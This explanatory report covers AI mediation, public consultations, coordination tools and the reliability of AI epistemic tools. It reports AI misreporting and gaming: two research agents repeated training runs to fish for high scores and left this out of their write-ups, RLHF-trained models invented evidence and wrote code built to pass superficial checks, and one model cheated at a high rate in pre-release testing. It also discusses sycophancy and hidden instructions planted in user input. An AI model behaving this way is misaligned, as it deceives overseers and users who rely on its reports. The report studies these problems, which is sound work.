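6. The system drafted new statements that took account of the critiques. People ranked these too, then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The simulated election favours compromises. Suppose statement A supports voting at 16, statement C opposes it, and statement B supports it for local elections only. The second model predicts that two people would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. B has the fewest first choices, but it wins because it beats both A and C three to two in head-to-head comparisons. The voting rule also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

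Tessler and colleagues ran several experiments with a total of 5,734 British adults. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who had some training and could earn a bonus. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. But the machine took only seconds, compared with several minutes for the human mediators.

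The 1,692 participants in the main experiments preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so the researchers also compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions that ignored them. Participants ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages for and against a position, so a group split 60 to 40 would score 20 and a unanimous one 100. After deliberation, the average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to four people in every hundred moving from the smaller side to the larger. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer together, so the mediation itself seems to have mattered. People also converged in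 rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that any good mediator might have this effect.

The machine's statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of people on average, and an analysis of the wording estimated that their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

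Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, but a representative sample of 200 people from the British population took part in a virtual citizens' assembly. They discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to get rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But the assembly had no expert witnesses and the machine could not check facts, so a false claim that everyone in a group believed could end up in their statement.

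### What followed in 2025 and 2026

The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, a language model that was already dated in 2024. Later work has focused more on how many people can take part and what the machine should produce. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up essay by Tessler and others, points out that a useful statement can list both what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, which gives the next meeting an agenda.

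The essay also warns that a statement meant to please a thousand people might say very little, and that it would be hard to check against a thousand opinions. It therefore suggests working in tiers, with a thousand residents seated at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could read the statements at every tier and see where their view dropped out. But if a tenth of residents share an objection and are spread evenly, it has only one supporter at each table, so it could be left out of every table's statement and never reach the later tiers.

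Deliberation still requires people to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this limit by letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates the whole process, with AI "lawmakers" whose positions stay fixed while a mediator repeatedly redrafts a statement. In *KITA AI*, Curto (2026) describes AI agents that play the people affected by a policy. If the agents fail to agree, the system reports the disagreement and the reasons for it instead of forcing a consensus.

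Simulated people are a doubtful substitute for real ones. According to its title, *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that AI groups agree too much. In a second, very small study, AI groups agreed too little when discussing the use of AI in hiring. Discussion among 20 people closed most of the gap between those with and without job-hunting experience, but two of the three simulations closed only about a third as much. AI representatives may help people prepare for a discussion, but these errors are a reason not to treat the representatives' conclusions as what people would have decided.

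### AI in public consultations

Governments have mostly used AI for the simpler job of sorting what people tell them. Several projects have used Polis, an open-source website where people post short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which appeal to all of them, an approach similar to bridging. Polis maps people's opinions but doesn't let them debate, because they cannot reply to one another.

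#### Bowling Green, Kentucky

In February and March 2025, Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, used Polis to ask what people wanted to see there over the next 25 years. The public report, *We Asked. You answered*, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 votes each. A tool from Jigsaw, Google's technology incubator, sorted their 3,940 ideas into 12 topics and measured how much agreement each idea attracted. The project team estimated that this saved 28 days of work, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*.

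More than half of the ideas won approval from at least 80% of the people who voted on them. This agreement is partly due to the question, since nearly everyone would like specialist doctors nearby and voters did not have to choose between doctors and lower taxes. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the project the largest town hall in United States history, although participants could not reply to one another.

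Apolitical puts participation at one in ten Bowling Green residents, but the site was open to the whole county, where the rate was about one in 18. Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* reported during the final week that the organisers did not collect demographic information, so they could not easily tell who had not taken part.

Riverfront redevelopment emerged as a priority, and the county then asked the federal government for funding. This is the clearest action that followed, though the county might have sought the money anyway. Planners have also sorted the ideas under the headings of the county's next formal plan.

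A national project called We the People avoided relying on self-selected volunteers. According to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, it recruited about 2,500 Americans at random from every congressional district and made sure the whole sample was representative by age, race, party and education.

#### California

California's programme, Engaged California, began with survivors of the January 2025 Los Angeles fires. They cast 3,977 votes on policy options and agreed on five top needs for rebuilding, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*.

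The programme then asked state employees how to make government more efficient. Only 1,469 of about 247,000 employees took part, and they left 2,477 comments. The office's account of the analysis, *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*, reports that the team had planned to have AI extract every proposed solution and count the most popular ones, but the comments were too long and tangled. The team sorted them into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead. Researchers labelled a sample by hand, AI labelled the rest, and people checked the results. When the AI could not place a comment, it sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes.

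The state is already acting on some of the employees' ideas, including faster hiring and better data sharing between agencies, according to the San Francisco Chronicle. A third consultation, about AI, opened to all Californians in May 2026. Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. In October, the governor's office promised that the results would help guide policy (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities*, 2026), which leaves open whether they will change any decision.

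In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, Gordon (2026) doubts that most governments will act on what they hear. Gordon has helped local governments consult the public for nearly two decades and finds that they reliably collect opinions but rarely use them, because holding a meeting brings political benefits and analysing the results brings few. AI makes the analysis much cheaper but does not change that incentive.

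### Delegates, arbitrators and auditors

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes more ambitious tools, including four for reaching and keeping agreements.

Fast facilitation would extend the Habermas Machine's approach to groups of 3 to 300 people. An AI system would interview each person privately, do background research, and map the main considerations and disagreements. It would also identify whose knowledge was most likely to change the overall assessment. It would then propose next steps and revise them until they had broad support.

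In automated negotiation, each side would have an AI delegate that learned what that side wanted and asked it questions when something important came up. The delegates would talk through a neutral mediator, which could hear both sides' secrets without passing them on. The mediator would look for deals that both sides would like, and each delegate would explain the proposed deals to its side.

Software could find trades that people miss. Suppose a council negotiating with a company cares most about night-time noise, while the company cares most about its building schedule. Each issue is worth 8 points to the side that cares more and 2 to the other. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each side 5 points, but letting each side decide the issue it cares about most gives each 8. With 20 yes-or-no issues, there are more than a million possible packages, which software could search but people couldn't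 discuss one by one.

AI arbitration would settle disputes about existing agreements. Before signing, both sides would confirm the system's interpretation of their contract. If a dispute arose, the system would collect documents, interview both sides and explain its ruling, and it might also release money held in advance. The loser could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or more for human auditors, and could finally go to court. This would make small promises worth enforcing, whereas a promise depends entirely on trust if arbitrating a £500 dispute costs £2,000.

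Confidential verification would let one organisation prove something to another without handing over its files. An AI auditor would read the first organisation's records, answer only the questions both had agreed on, report whether anyone had tried to mislead it, and then delete the data. If two rival states wanted to end an AI race but did not trust each other, an auditor might confirm that both had stopped without revealing how their systems worked.

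The table summarises Forethought's view of what is feasible.

| Tool | Possible with present models | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interviewing people, summarising views, drafting proposals | Reliable maps of a discussion in progress; resistance to users who lie or hide instructions to the AI in their answers |
| Negotiation delegates | Low-stakes deals, such as choosing topics for a meeting | Security for valuable secrets; delegates that serve their users' real interests instead of pleasing them |
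| Arbitration | Reading contracts, gathering documents and explaining rulings in simple cases | Judging conflicting evidence about physical events; neutrality that both sides can verify; recognition by courts |
| Confidential verification | Prototypes, and perhaps parts of legal and financial audits | Proof that the auditor runs the agreed code, leaks nothing and has seen genuine records |

Better models should improve drafting and judgement, but they will not automatically provide security or neutrality. A very capable mediator can still leak secrets or favour the company that runs it. Some high-stakes versions of these tools would also rely on cryptography, and the discoveries of late 2026 showed that methods in current use can be weaker than their users believe. Arbitration is easier to introduce gradually, because an AI system can make non-binding rulings on the same cases as human arbitrators.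 This would show how often the system agreed with them, but not which was right when they disagreed.

### Why a mediator cannot stop all bluffing

Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do better by misstating their position, even to a trustworthy mediator. The best-known proof, published by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite in 1983, concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them and cannot be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

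In one version of the standard example, a council is selling land to a company. The land is worth v to the company and c to the council, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A mediator asks the company for a sealed offer and the council for a sealed demand. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

Suppose the council always tells the truth and the land is worth 0.6 to the company. If the company also tells the truth, it gets the land 60% of the time at an average price of 0.45. If it pretends the land is worth only 0.4, it gets the land 40% of the time at an average price of 0.30.

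Expected gain from honesty: 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.45) = 0.09

Expected gain from bluffing: 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.30) = 0.12

The company therefore does better by bluffing, and the council has a similar reason to exaggerate. The two settle into an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its strategy. This auction has more than one equilibrium, but in the one where each side's figure rises in a straight line with its true value, they submit:

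Company's offer = (2/3)v + 1/12

Council's demand = (2/3)c + 1/4

The offer is at least as high as the demand only when:

v − c ≥ 1/4

If the land is worth 0.6 to the company and 0.4 to the council, the company offers 0.48 and the council demands 0.52. They don't trade, although a price of 0.50 would have left both better off.

To find the total loss, let d be the gain from a deal, v − c. For positive gains, the probability density of d is 1 − d, because large gains need an unusually high value and an unusually low cost. The expected gains are then:

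If every worthwhile deal happens: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 0 to 1 = 1/6

If only deals with d ≥ 1/4 happen: ∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

Bluffing prevents 44% of the worthwhile deals but reduces the possible gains by only about 16%, because the deals it prevents are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can achieve an average gain above 9/64 under the same conditions, so a more intelligent mediator could not either. For every worthwhile deal to happen, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from those deals.

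AI could still help by changing the conditions. If an auditor could confirm from the council's accounts what the land was worth to it, the council could not bluff about that value. But no accounts record how badly a government wants a ceasefire. Better estimates might also be enough. If everyone knew that the land was worth at least 0.6 to the company and at most 0.4 to the council, a fixed price of 0.5 would always leave both better off. Reputation can discourage bluffing between parties who deal with each other often.

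Forethought hopes to design systems in which bluffing rarely helps the bluffer, or in which it is hard to tell when it would help. The second approach may not last, because AI delegates should be much better than people at working out when to bluff.

People can also gain by exaggerating when a tool only looks for agreement, depending on how it combines their views. The mediator in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* picks the statement with the highest average rating. Suppose four people rate statement X at 5 out of 7 and statement Y at 4, while a fifth rates X at 3 and Y at 5. X wins by 4.6 to 4.2. If the fifth person claims to rate X at 1 and Y at 7, the averages switch and Y wins. In a head-to-head vote, X would still win because four of the five prefer it. Ranking still allows some tactical voting, but it stops people from gaining influence just by giving more extreme ratings.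 *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) found that language models helped simulated groups agree sooner, but left the problem of participants misreporting their preferences to future research.

### Who agreed, and to what?

A system that people reward for agreement may learn to hide their disagreements with vague wording. Everyone in the town might endorse "growth that respects our community", including those who want the data centre and those who would fight it in court. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a deeper version of this objection from a critic named Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes a fair process or a settled disagreement. They may, but high approval doesn't show whether people accepted a compromise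 or just liked the vague wording. Asking them afterwards what the statement commits them to would help distinguish the two.

People may also reject a result because of how the group reached it. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 professional facilitators on six continents. Most welcomed AI for sorting thousands of comments but did not want it to speed up difficult discussions, because the shared effort of listening and compromising helps people accept the outcome. Some also saw AI's perfect memory as a drawback, since groups often make progress by dropping old complaints. These concerns apply most strongly to AI representatives, which would spare people the effort of listening and compromising altogether.

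*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports research in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. If those who stay away differ politically from those who join, even a perfectly fair mediator would produce a skewed result.

Manipulated input is a more direct threat. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that AI can fake public opinion, and argues that governments need to protect consultations from such manipulation while using AI to improve them. In Bowling Green, the average idea received about 263 votes, so about 70 fake accounts could have lifted a typical idea from 75% support to above 80%. Checking identities would make this harder, but might put off immigrants and others who are wary of officials.

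An AI mediator can also distort the result. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how an AI system that slants the opinions people exchange can change the opinion the group settles on. If many councils used tools built on the same AI model, their opinions might all shift in the same direction.

### Cartels, coups and the "defense-favoured" reply

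Tools that help people cooperate also help criminals, and they may help most where the partners don't trust each other. Suppose three building firms secretly agree to keep prices high. Over ten months, each earns 10 units a month if everyone keeps to the deal. A firm that secretly undercuts the others earns 15 a month until they notice and 4 a month afterwards:

Keeping to the deal: 10 × 10 = 100

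Cheating, noticed after six months: (6 × 15) + (4 × 4) = 106

Cheating, noticed after one month: (1 × 15) + (9 × 4) = 51

A cartel tends to collapse without good monitoring because its members can profit by cheating, and its collapse is good for customers. A confidential AI auditor that caught cheating within a month would hold the cartel together, and would hold an arms-control treaty together for the same reason. Forethought is particularly concerned that AI companies could collude against everyone else.

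Forethought also sketches a matchmaking tool that would privately learn what people want and introduce those with common aims. Such a tool could help officers plot a coup. An officer might join only if enough others did, but asking them could be fatal. The tool could tell the officers when enough of them were willing. It could equally tell citizens under a dictatorship that their neighbours also wanted change. Letting outsiders see the data would allow governments to use it for surveillance, but if nobody could see it, criminals could use the tool to collude, and Forethought has no settled answer to this problem.

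Its general reply is to build "defense-favoured" versions, which help people protect themselves more than they help anyone do harm. It argues that someone will build these tools anyway, probably with less care, and that the benefits are very large because society can use the tools to organise against cartels and plotters. It also argues that some versions are hard to misuse. One example is open facilitation, where everyone can see the result. Another is software that looks for dangerous loopholes in constitutions and company rules. A plotter could exploit the loopholes it found, but if everyone had the software, others could close them first.

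A third tool would apply confidential auditing to governments. It would compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and report only the mismatches. Forethought mentions the British Post Office, whose faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Earlier checks might have exposed the problem, as long as the Post Office had not tampered with its records.

The reply is convincing for open tools but weaker for secret ones. Secrecy helps a small group that could not organise in public more than a large majority that already could. If someone will build a tool anyway, that is a reason to influence its design, but not necessarily to speed up its arrival. Forethought itself calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question and says it has seen no convincing analysis of which versions are best.

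Within a country, the law could require auditors to keep sealed records that a court could open if it suspected a cartel. That would deter some abuse, although firms could still run their own unregistered auditor. Rival states checking each other's AI projects would probably not accept a court with that power, so their agreements, which most need confidential verification, would also be the hardest to supervise.

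## How the tools themselves could mislead

A forecaster, fact-checker or AI adviser can mislead people even if its developers mean well. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought considers what could go wrong once AI systems do much of the work of building such tools. Three of its worries are easy to confuse:

- Epistemic misalignment: a tool steers its users' beliefs away from the truth in ways they fail to detect. For example, an AI adviser that has learned to give reassuring answers persuades a government that digital minds can't suffer. Ministers find the argument clear and write it into law.
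- Trust lock-in: people go on relying on a tool that doesn't deserve it, because it is hard to displace. A mediocre fact-checker becomes the default in most browsers and recommends itself whenever users ask which one is best. A better one launched two years later attracts hardly anyone.
- Epistemic power concentration: whoever has the best tools turns better information into money or influence, and uses it to stay ahead. An investment firm with a slightly better forecaster than its rivals earns enough to buy more computing power, which widens its lead.

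Power can become concentrated even if every tool is accurate, and the public may still trust a tool whose faults experts know well. These problems therefore have different remedies. Better tests could expose a misaligned tool, making it easier to switch tools would reduce lock-in, and wide access would limit the advantage of the richest users.

A tool can be misaligned without having goals of its own. But if some AI systems did seek power, they would have a reason to mislead people on questions where nobody could check their answers.

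### Three tasks and their ground truth

Developers need some way to tell which answers are good before they can train a tool to give them. Forethought thinks coding agents are so good partly because it is easy to check whether a program works. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly notes that many tests have found research agents making progress, but on narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

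| Task | What shows that an answer was right | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The event happens or doesn't | Long-range forecasts that nobody can score in time |
| Tracking misinformation | Evidence and sources, which people may dispute | Trust lock-in |
| Conceptual research | The judgement of readers, which is unreliable | Epistemic misalignment |

Forecasting is the easiest case. A misinformation tracker usually has some evidence to work from, but people disagree about which sources to believe, so a widely trusted tool gains great influence over what people accept as true.

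Conceptual research means clarifying ideas, such as what it would take for a machine to be conscious. Bad explanations, like good ones, can leave readers feeling that they finally understand. Forethought expects tools for this work to be fairly useful at first, because general-purpose models make sensible judgements. Problems arise when developers try to make the tools excellent, because they have no reliable measure of quality to aim for.

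Expert agreement is a poor substitute for known correct answers. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, points out that philosophers do not converge on questions such as free will or moral realism, and that theories return after supposedly being refuted. Functionalism, roughly the view that a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, was a "dead letter" until interest in AI revived it. An AI system trained to match philosophers' views in one decade might have learned a different answer in the next.

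### Training on approval

When developers can't check answers directly, they can ask people which ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. This training rewards correct answers if people can recognise them, but otherwise it rewards whatever makes an answer look correct.

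*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how often people approved a model's work with how often it was correct, using questions whose answers the researchers knew. One model answered questions about long passages and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs, but the models were hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading test, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model had learned to write code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to run.

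Approval then becomes weaker evidence. Suppose half of a tool's answers are right and people approve 80% of those. If they also approve 41% of the wrong ones, an approved answer has a 66% chance of being right:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.41) = 0.66

If they approve 65% of the wrong ones, the chance falls to 55%, although the tool has become more popular.

The models in this experiment were small and are now old, and people with more time would have caught more errors. Newer evidence also suggests that human preferences don't fully explain sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models for sycophancy at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four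 of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

Much of this sycophancy seems to come from general text and from the example conversations that developers use earlier in training. People may have written or chosen some of those examples to please users, so human approval could still play an indirect part. Sycophancy also differs from making wrong answers convincing, which Wen and colleagues measured. But a developer who dropped preference training could easily still end up with a sycophantic model.

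### What current models do

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default version of GPT-5.4-mini with versions given different instructions. On one benchmark, the default version agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, compared with 55% for a version told to put accuracy first. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the default version was accurate 60% of the time and the accuracy-first version 82%.

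The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on emails. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than every other version, and less trustworthy than the default. This counts against MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that users will choose honest models, although truthfulness was the value people in an international survey most often said they wanted from AI. Versions told to be more sycophantic earned no better ratings than the default, so these ratings suggest that a company might lose some approval by removing flattery but wouldn't gain any by adding more.

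*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of two models as research agents, run by the research group Epoch AI. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none.

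Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless reported better results than their work justified. Both had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a high score by luck, and both had acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the figures. Claude Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or that other people had invented them. The descriptions weren't directly untrue, so someone checking them sentence by sentence might have found nothing wrong.

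This is good evidence that current AI systems can mislead people without anyone asking them to, but weaker evidence of epistemic misalignment, which has to escape detection. Epoch's researchers could rerun the numbers, read the agents' notes and compare the results with a known method. A government that asked the same agents for a theory of digital rights would have no known answer to check it against. The effects on users are also uncertain. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of the finished emails, although people who talked with the accuracy-first version were more likely to become less confident.

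### Who judges the judges?

A developer could replace human raters with an AI judge, but the judge also has to learn what a good answer looks like. If people taught it, it may share their weaknesses. If another AI system did, someone has to check that system, and so on. Forethought calls this a regress, and asks how developers can make sure small errors shrink from one system to the next instead of growing.

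*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought by the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful. Philosophers would grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever they conclude. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that two equally skilled systems might reach opposite conclusions, one Kantian and one utilitarian, and that at some level judges might no longer be able to recognise better work. If a judge mistook elegance for insight, its successors could learn to be elegant instead of insightful, and the philosophers who graded the first systems would be the least able to notice.

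The regress matters most if AI is about to make large decisions easier to take. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about this problem for years, worries that AI may be poor at philosophy just when those decisions depend on it. We understand fairly well why scientific methods work, but much less about how philosophy makes progress, so developers don't know what to train for. People also often fail to recognise good philosophy, and even if a model had learned to do it, they might not know how to get the model to use that ability. Forethought's examples of possible mistakes are handing the universe to digital minds that feel nothing and mistreating digital minds that do feel.

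Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that AI could in principle find the right answers to important moral questions, and that it would probably get closer than people even if it failed. Evolution didn't select humans for philosophical ability, yet they seem to know some things they can't verify, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros expect AI to speed up philosophical progress significantly, with an effect that could be comparable to that of the invention of writing.

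Neither argument fully answers Dai. Even if AI were better than people at philosophy, its progress there could still lag behind its progress in technology. People might then have to decide what to do with digital minds years before anyone, human or AI, had a good answer, so delay would be more valuable than making AI slightly better at philosophy.

### Testing the remedies

Researchers could find out which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, proposes testing different kinds of AI help on forecasts about the next 1 to 12 months. A lesson such as "arguments from analogy work badly" could guide advice about the distant future, whereas a 100,000-word prompt that happened to work would be hard to generalise from. In a second experiment, a hostile team would make the AI as subtly misleading as possible. If volunteers accepted terrible forecasts without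 noticing, people should assume that a deceptive AI system could mislead them too. These experiments are practical now, but a method that works on next year's elections may fail on ethical questions, because no later event shows which answer was right.

Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One approach is to make the system break its argument into small steps that people can check. If one step in a 50-step argument is false, someone who checks ten at random has only a 20% chance of finding it. If the system makes one false step in each of 20 such arguments, the chance of catching at least one is about 99%. Spot checks will therefore usually expose a system that lies often, but will probably miss one that lies only once, on an important occasion. They also miss omissions, which were mainly what was wrong with the two agents' write-ups, because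 people can only check the steps they are shown.

Self-play avoids human judges by having a system train against itself. It works in games such as Go because the rules decide who won. A system that wrote and attacked mathematical proofs could use a proof checker to decide. But in an argument about justice, someone has to pick the winner, which brings back the regress. Forethought wants researchers to look for training loops that they have some reason to expect will lead to the truth, and to start now, because models may be able to benefit from a good loop before they can invent one. It doesn't yet have an example for conceptual research.

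Open and auditable systems would let outsiders inspect how a tool works and settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. An audit could reveal hidden instructions to favour a sponsor, and the prospect of an audit could deter people from adding them. Audits are less likely to find faults that the developers don't know about. Wen and colleagues tested a method that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work it had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance at detecting misleading answers produced by ordinary training.

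Another remedy is to compare several systems. Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman to build AI systems that reason in different ways, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then use those systems on questions whose answers can't be checked. The plan assumes that systems that reason well on the first kind of question will also reason well on the second, which is doubtful. In OLMo 3, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after a final stage of training that rewards verifiably correct answers.

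Agreement between systems is only strong evidence if they make different mistakes. Suppose three systems each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time:

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.98

Now suppose they share a flaw that makes all three wrong on a tenth of the questions, and that their other errors are independent. Each is still right 80% of the time, but a unanimous answer is right only 86% of the time. Systems trained on much the same human writing could easily share such a flaw. Finnveden suggests having groups with different political views train their own truth-seeking systems, which would at least make a shared political bias less likely.

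Independent evaluators could publish how often each AI system says false things, contradicts itself or becomes evasive when a question touches its maker's interests. Forethought thinks that organisations with good incentives and little money should consider this, because evaluating a tool costs less than building a rival. But access to a model can come with restrictions on publishing. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. OpenAI let METR see the model's raw reasoning, which was valuable, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this, but readers still can't tell whether OpenAI objected to any findings. For the public to fully rely on an evaluator, it would need the right to publish without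 the company's approval.

### Norms for AI advisers

Finnveden proposes that developers should publish how their systems decide what to tell people, that AI systems should not tell different audiences contradictory things, and that nobody should be able to pay for someone else's AI system to favour them.

OpenAI has gone a long way towards the first by publishing its model specification. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the document around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what a model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Another value is to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

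The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what a person really wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). It says the model should raise facts and consequences the user may have missed, then leave the decision to the user. Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they give little guidance in hard cases.

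A company that publishes principles for its AI models may not apply them everywhere. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, objects that a company could later keep its real rules secret unless it had promised not to, or could give different rules to the more powerful models it uses internally. The *Model Spec* (2025) promised further transparency when OpenAI significantly adapts its models' behaviour, but it only encouraged businesses that build on those models to follow the same transparency principles. Someone using an AI adviser built by one of those businesses might therefore never learn what instructions it had.

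Current models seem far from meeting the second norm. Naveed and Fain's default model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If that rate held for users on both sides, the model agreed with both sides on at least 43% of the questions (71.7% + 71.7% − 100% = 43.4%). For the accuracy-first version, the minimum is about 10%. Instructions can therefore greatly reduce contradictions, although users may like the result less.

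Someone could pay to bias a tool's answers. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version of the spec, says that models should avoid pursuing an agenda to steer users, but also that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. Overriding this one is reasonable for a shop's chatbot, which everyone expects to recommend the shop's goods, but it would be a serious problem in an adviser that people believed to be impartial. No single answer would reveal a payment, so enforcing a norm against paid bias would require access to contracts as well as tests of the model.

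#### Laws against falsehood

Governments could turn some of these norms into law. Finnveden thinks a ban on blatant falsehoods by AI systems might be good if courts applied it reasonably and set a high threshold, but could be very bad if it were used to push political agendas. Suppose a government publishes a flattering unemployment figure and an AI adviser explains why economists doubt it. Under a badly written law, a regulator appointed by that government could fine the developer for spreading falsehoods. Other developers would then train their systems to repeat official figures, and users would lose one way to find out when the government was wrong.

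Rules against secret payments and contradictory statements are safer because regulators can enforce them without deciding what is true. They would still need limits, because a hostile regulator could treat legitimate differences in explanation as contradictions, such as when an adviser explains a tax one way to a child and another way to an accountant.

### When to release a tool

A developer with an early version of a fact-checking tool has to choose between two risks. Launching it could entrench a mediocre product, while waiting could leave the field to a worse one. Suppose the early version is worth 60 points to society, a finished version would be worth 90, and a careless rival's product is worth 40. Let L be the chance that whichever product launches first becomes locked in, and q the chance that the rival launches if the developer waits. If nothing becomes locked in, people eventually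 get the finished version. The expected values are:

Launch now: 90 − 30L

Wait: 90 − 50Lq

Launching is better when q is above 60%, however likely lock-in is, because a greater chance of lock-in makes both mistakes worse in the same proportion. The choice depends on how likely the rival is to fill the gap and how bad its product is. Forethought's view that some tool will get the advantage of being first in any case implies that q is close to 100%. But developers have a motive to overestimate how bad their rivals' products are. If the rival's product were also worth 60, launching first would never be the better choice.

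Developers can also make an early launch less risky. They could publish the tool's error rate, let users take their data elsewhere, and display rival tools' answers alongside the tool's own. An early launch produces feedback from users and starts a track record.

Whether to release a tool early also depends on its task. Releasing a forecaster early does little lasting harm, since its scores will soon show whether it is any good. Releasing a misinformation tracker early has a larger benefit, because a propagandist could otherwise release one first, but only if outsiders can audit it. Forethought worries that people may adopt tools for conceptual research before anyone can tell whether they help. People could start using an early version just because its output is satisfying to read, and neither they nor its developer would have a good way to find out that it was wrong.

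## Which tools to build first, and who would use them

Money, skilled people and officials' attention are limited, so developers have to choose where to start. The main research agendas propose many of the same tools but disagree about which should come first and who should get them.

Finnveden, writing for Forethought in 2024, prioritised AI companies and governments as users and favoured work that would stay useful as models improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted better collective decision-making because it would help with challenges nobody had foreseen. By 2026, Forethought was sketching products for individuals and the public as well as for institutions. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) pays people to try such ideas through a fellowship called AI for Human Reasoning.

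| Agenda | Early priorities | Intended users | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
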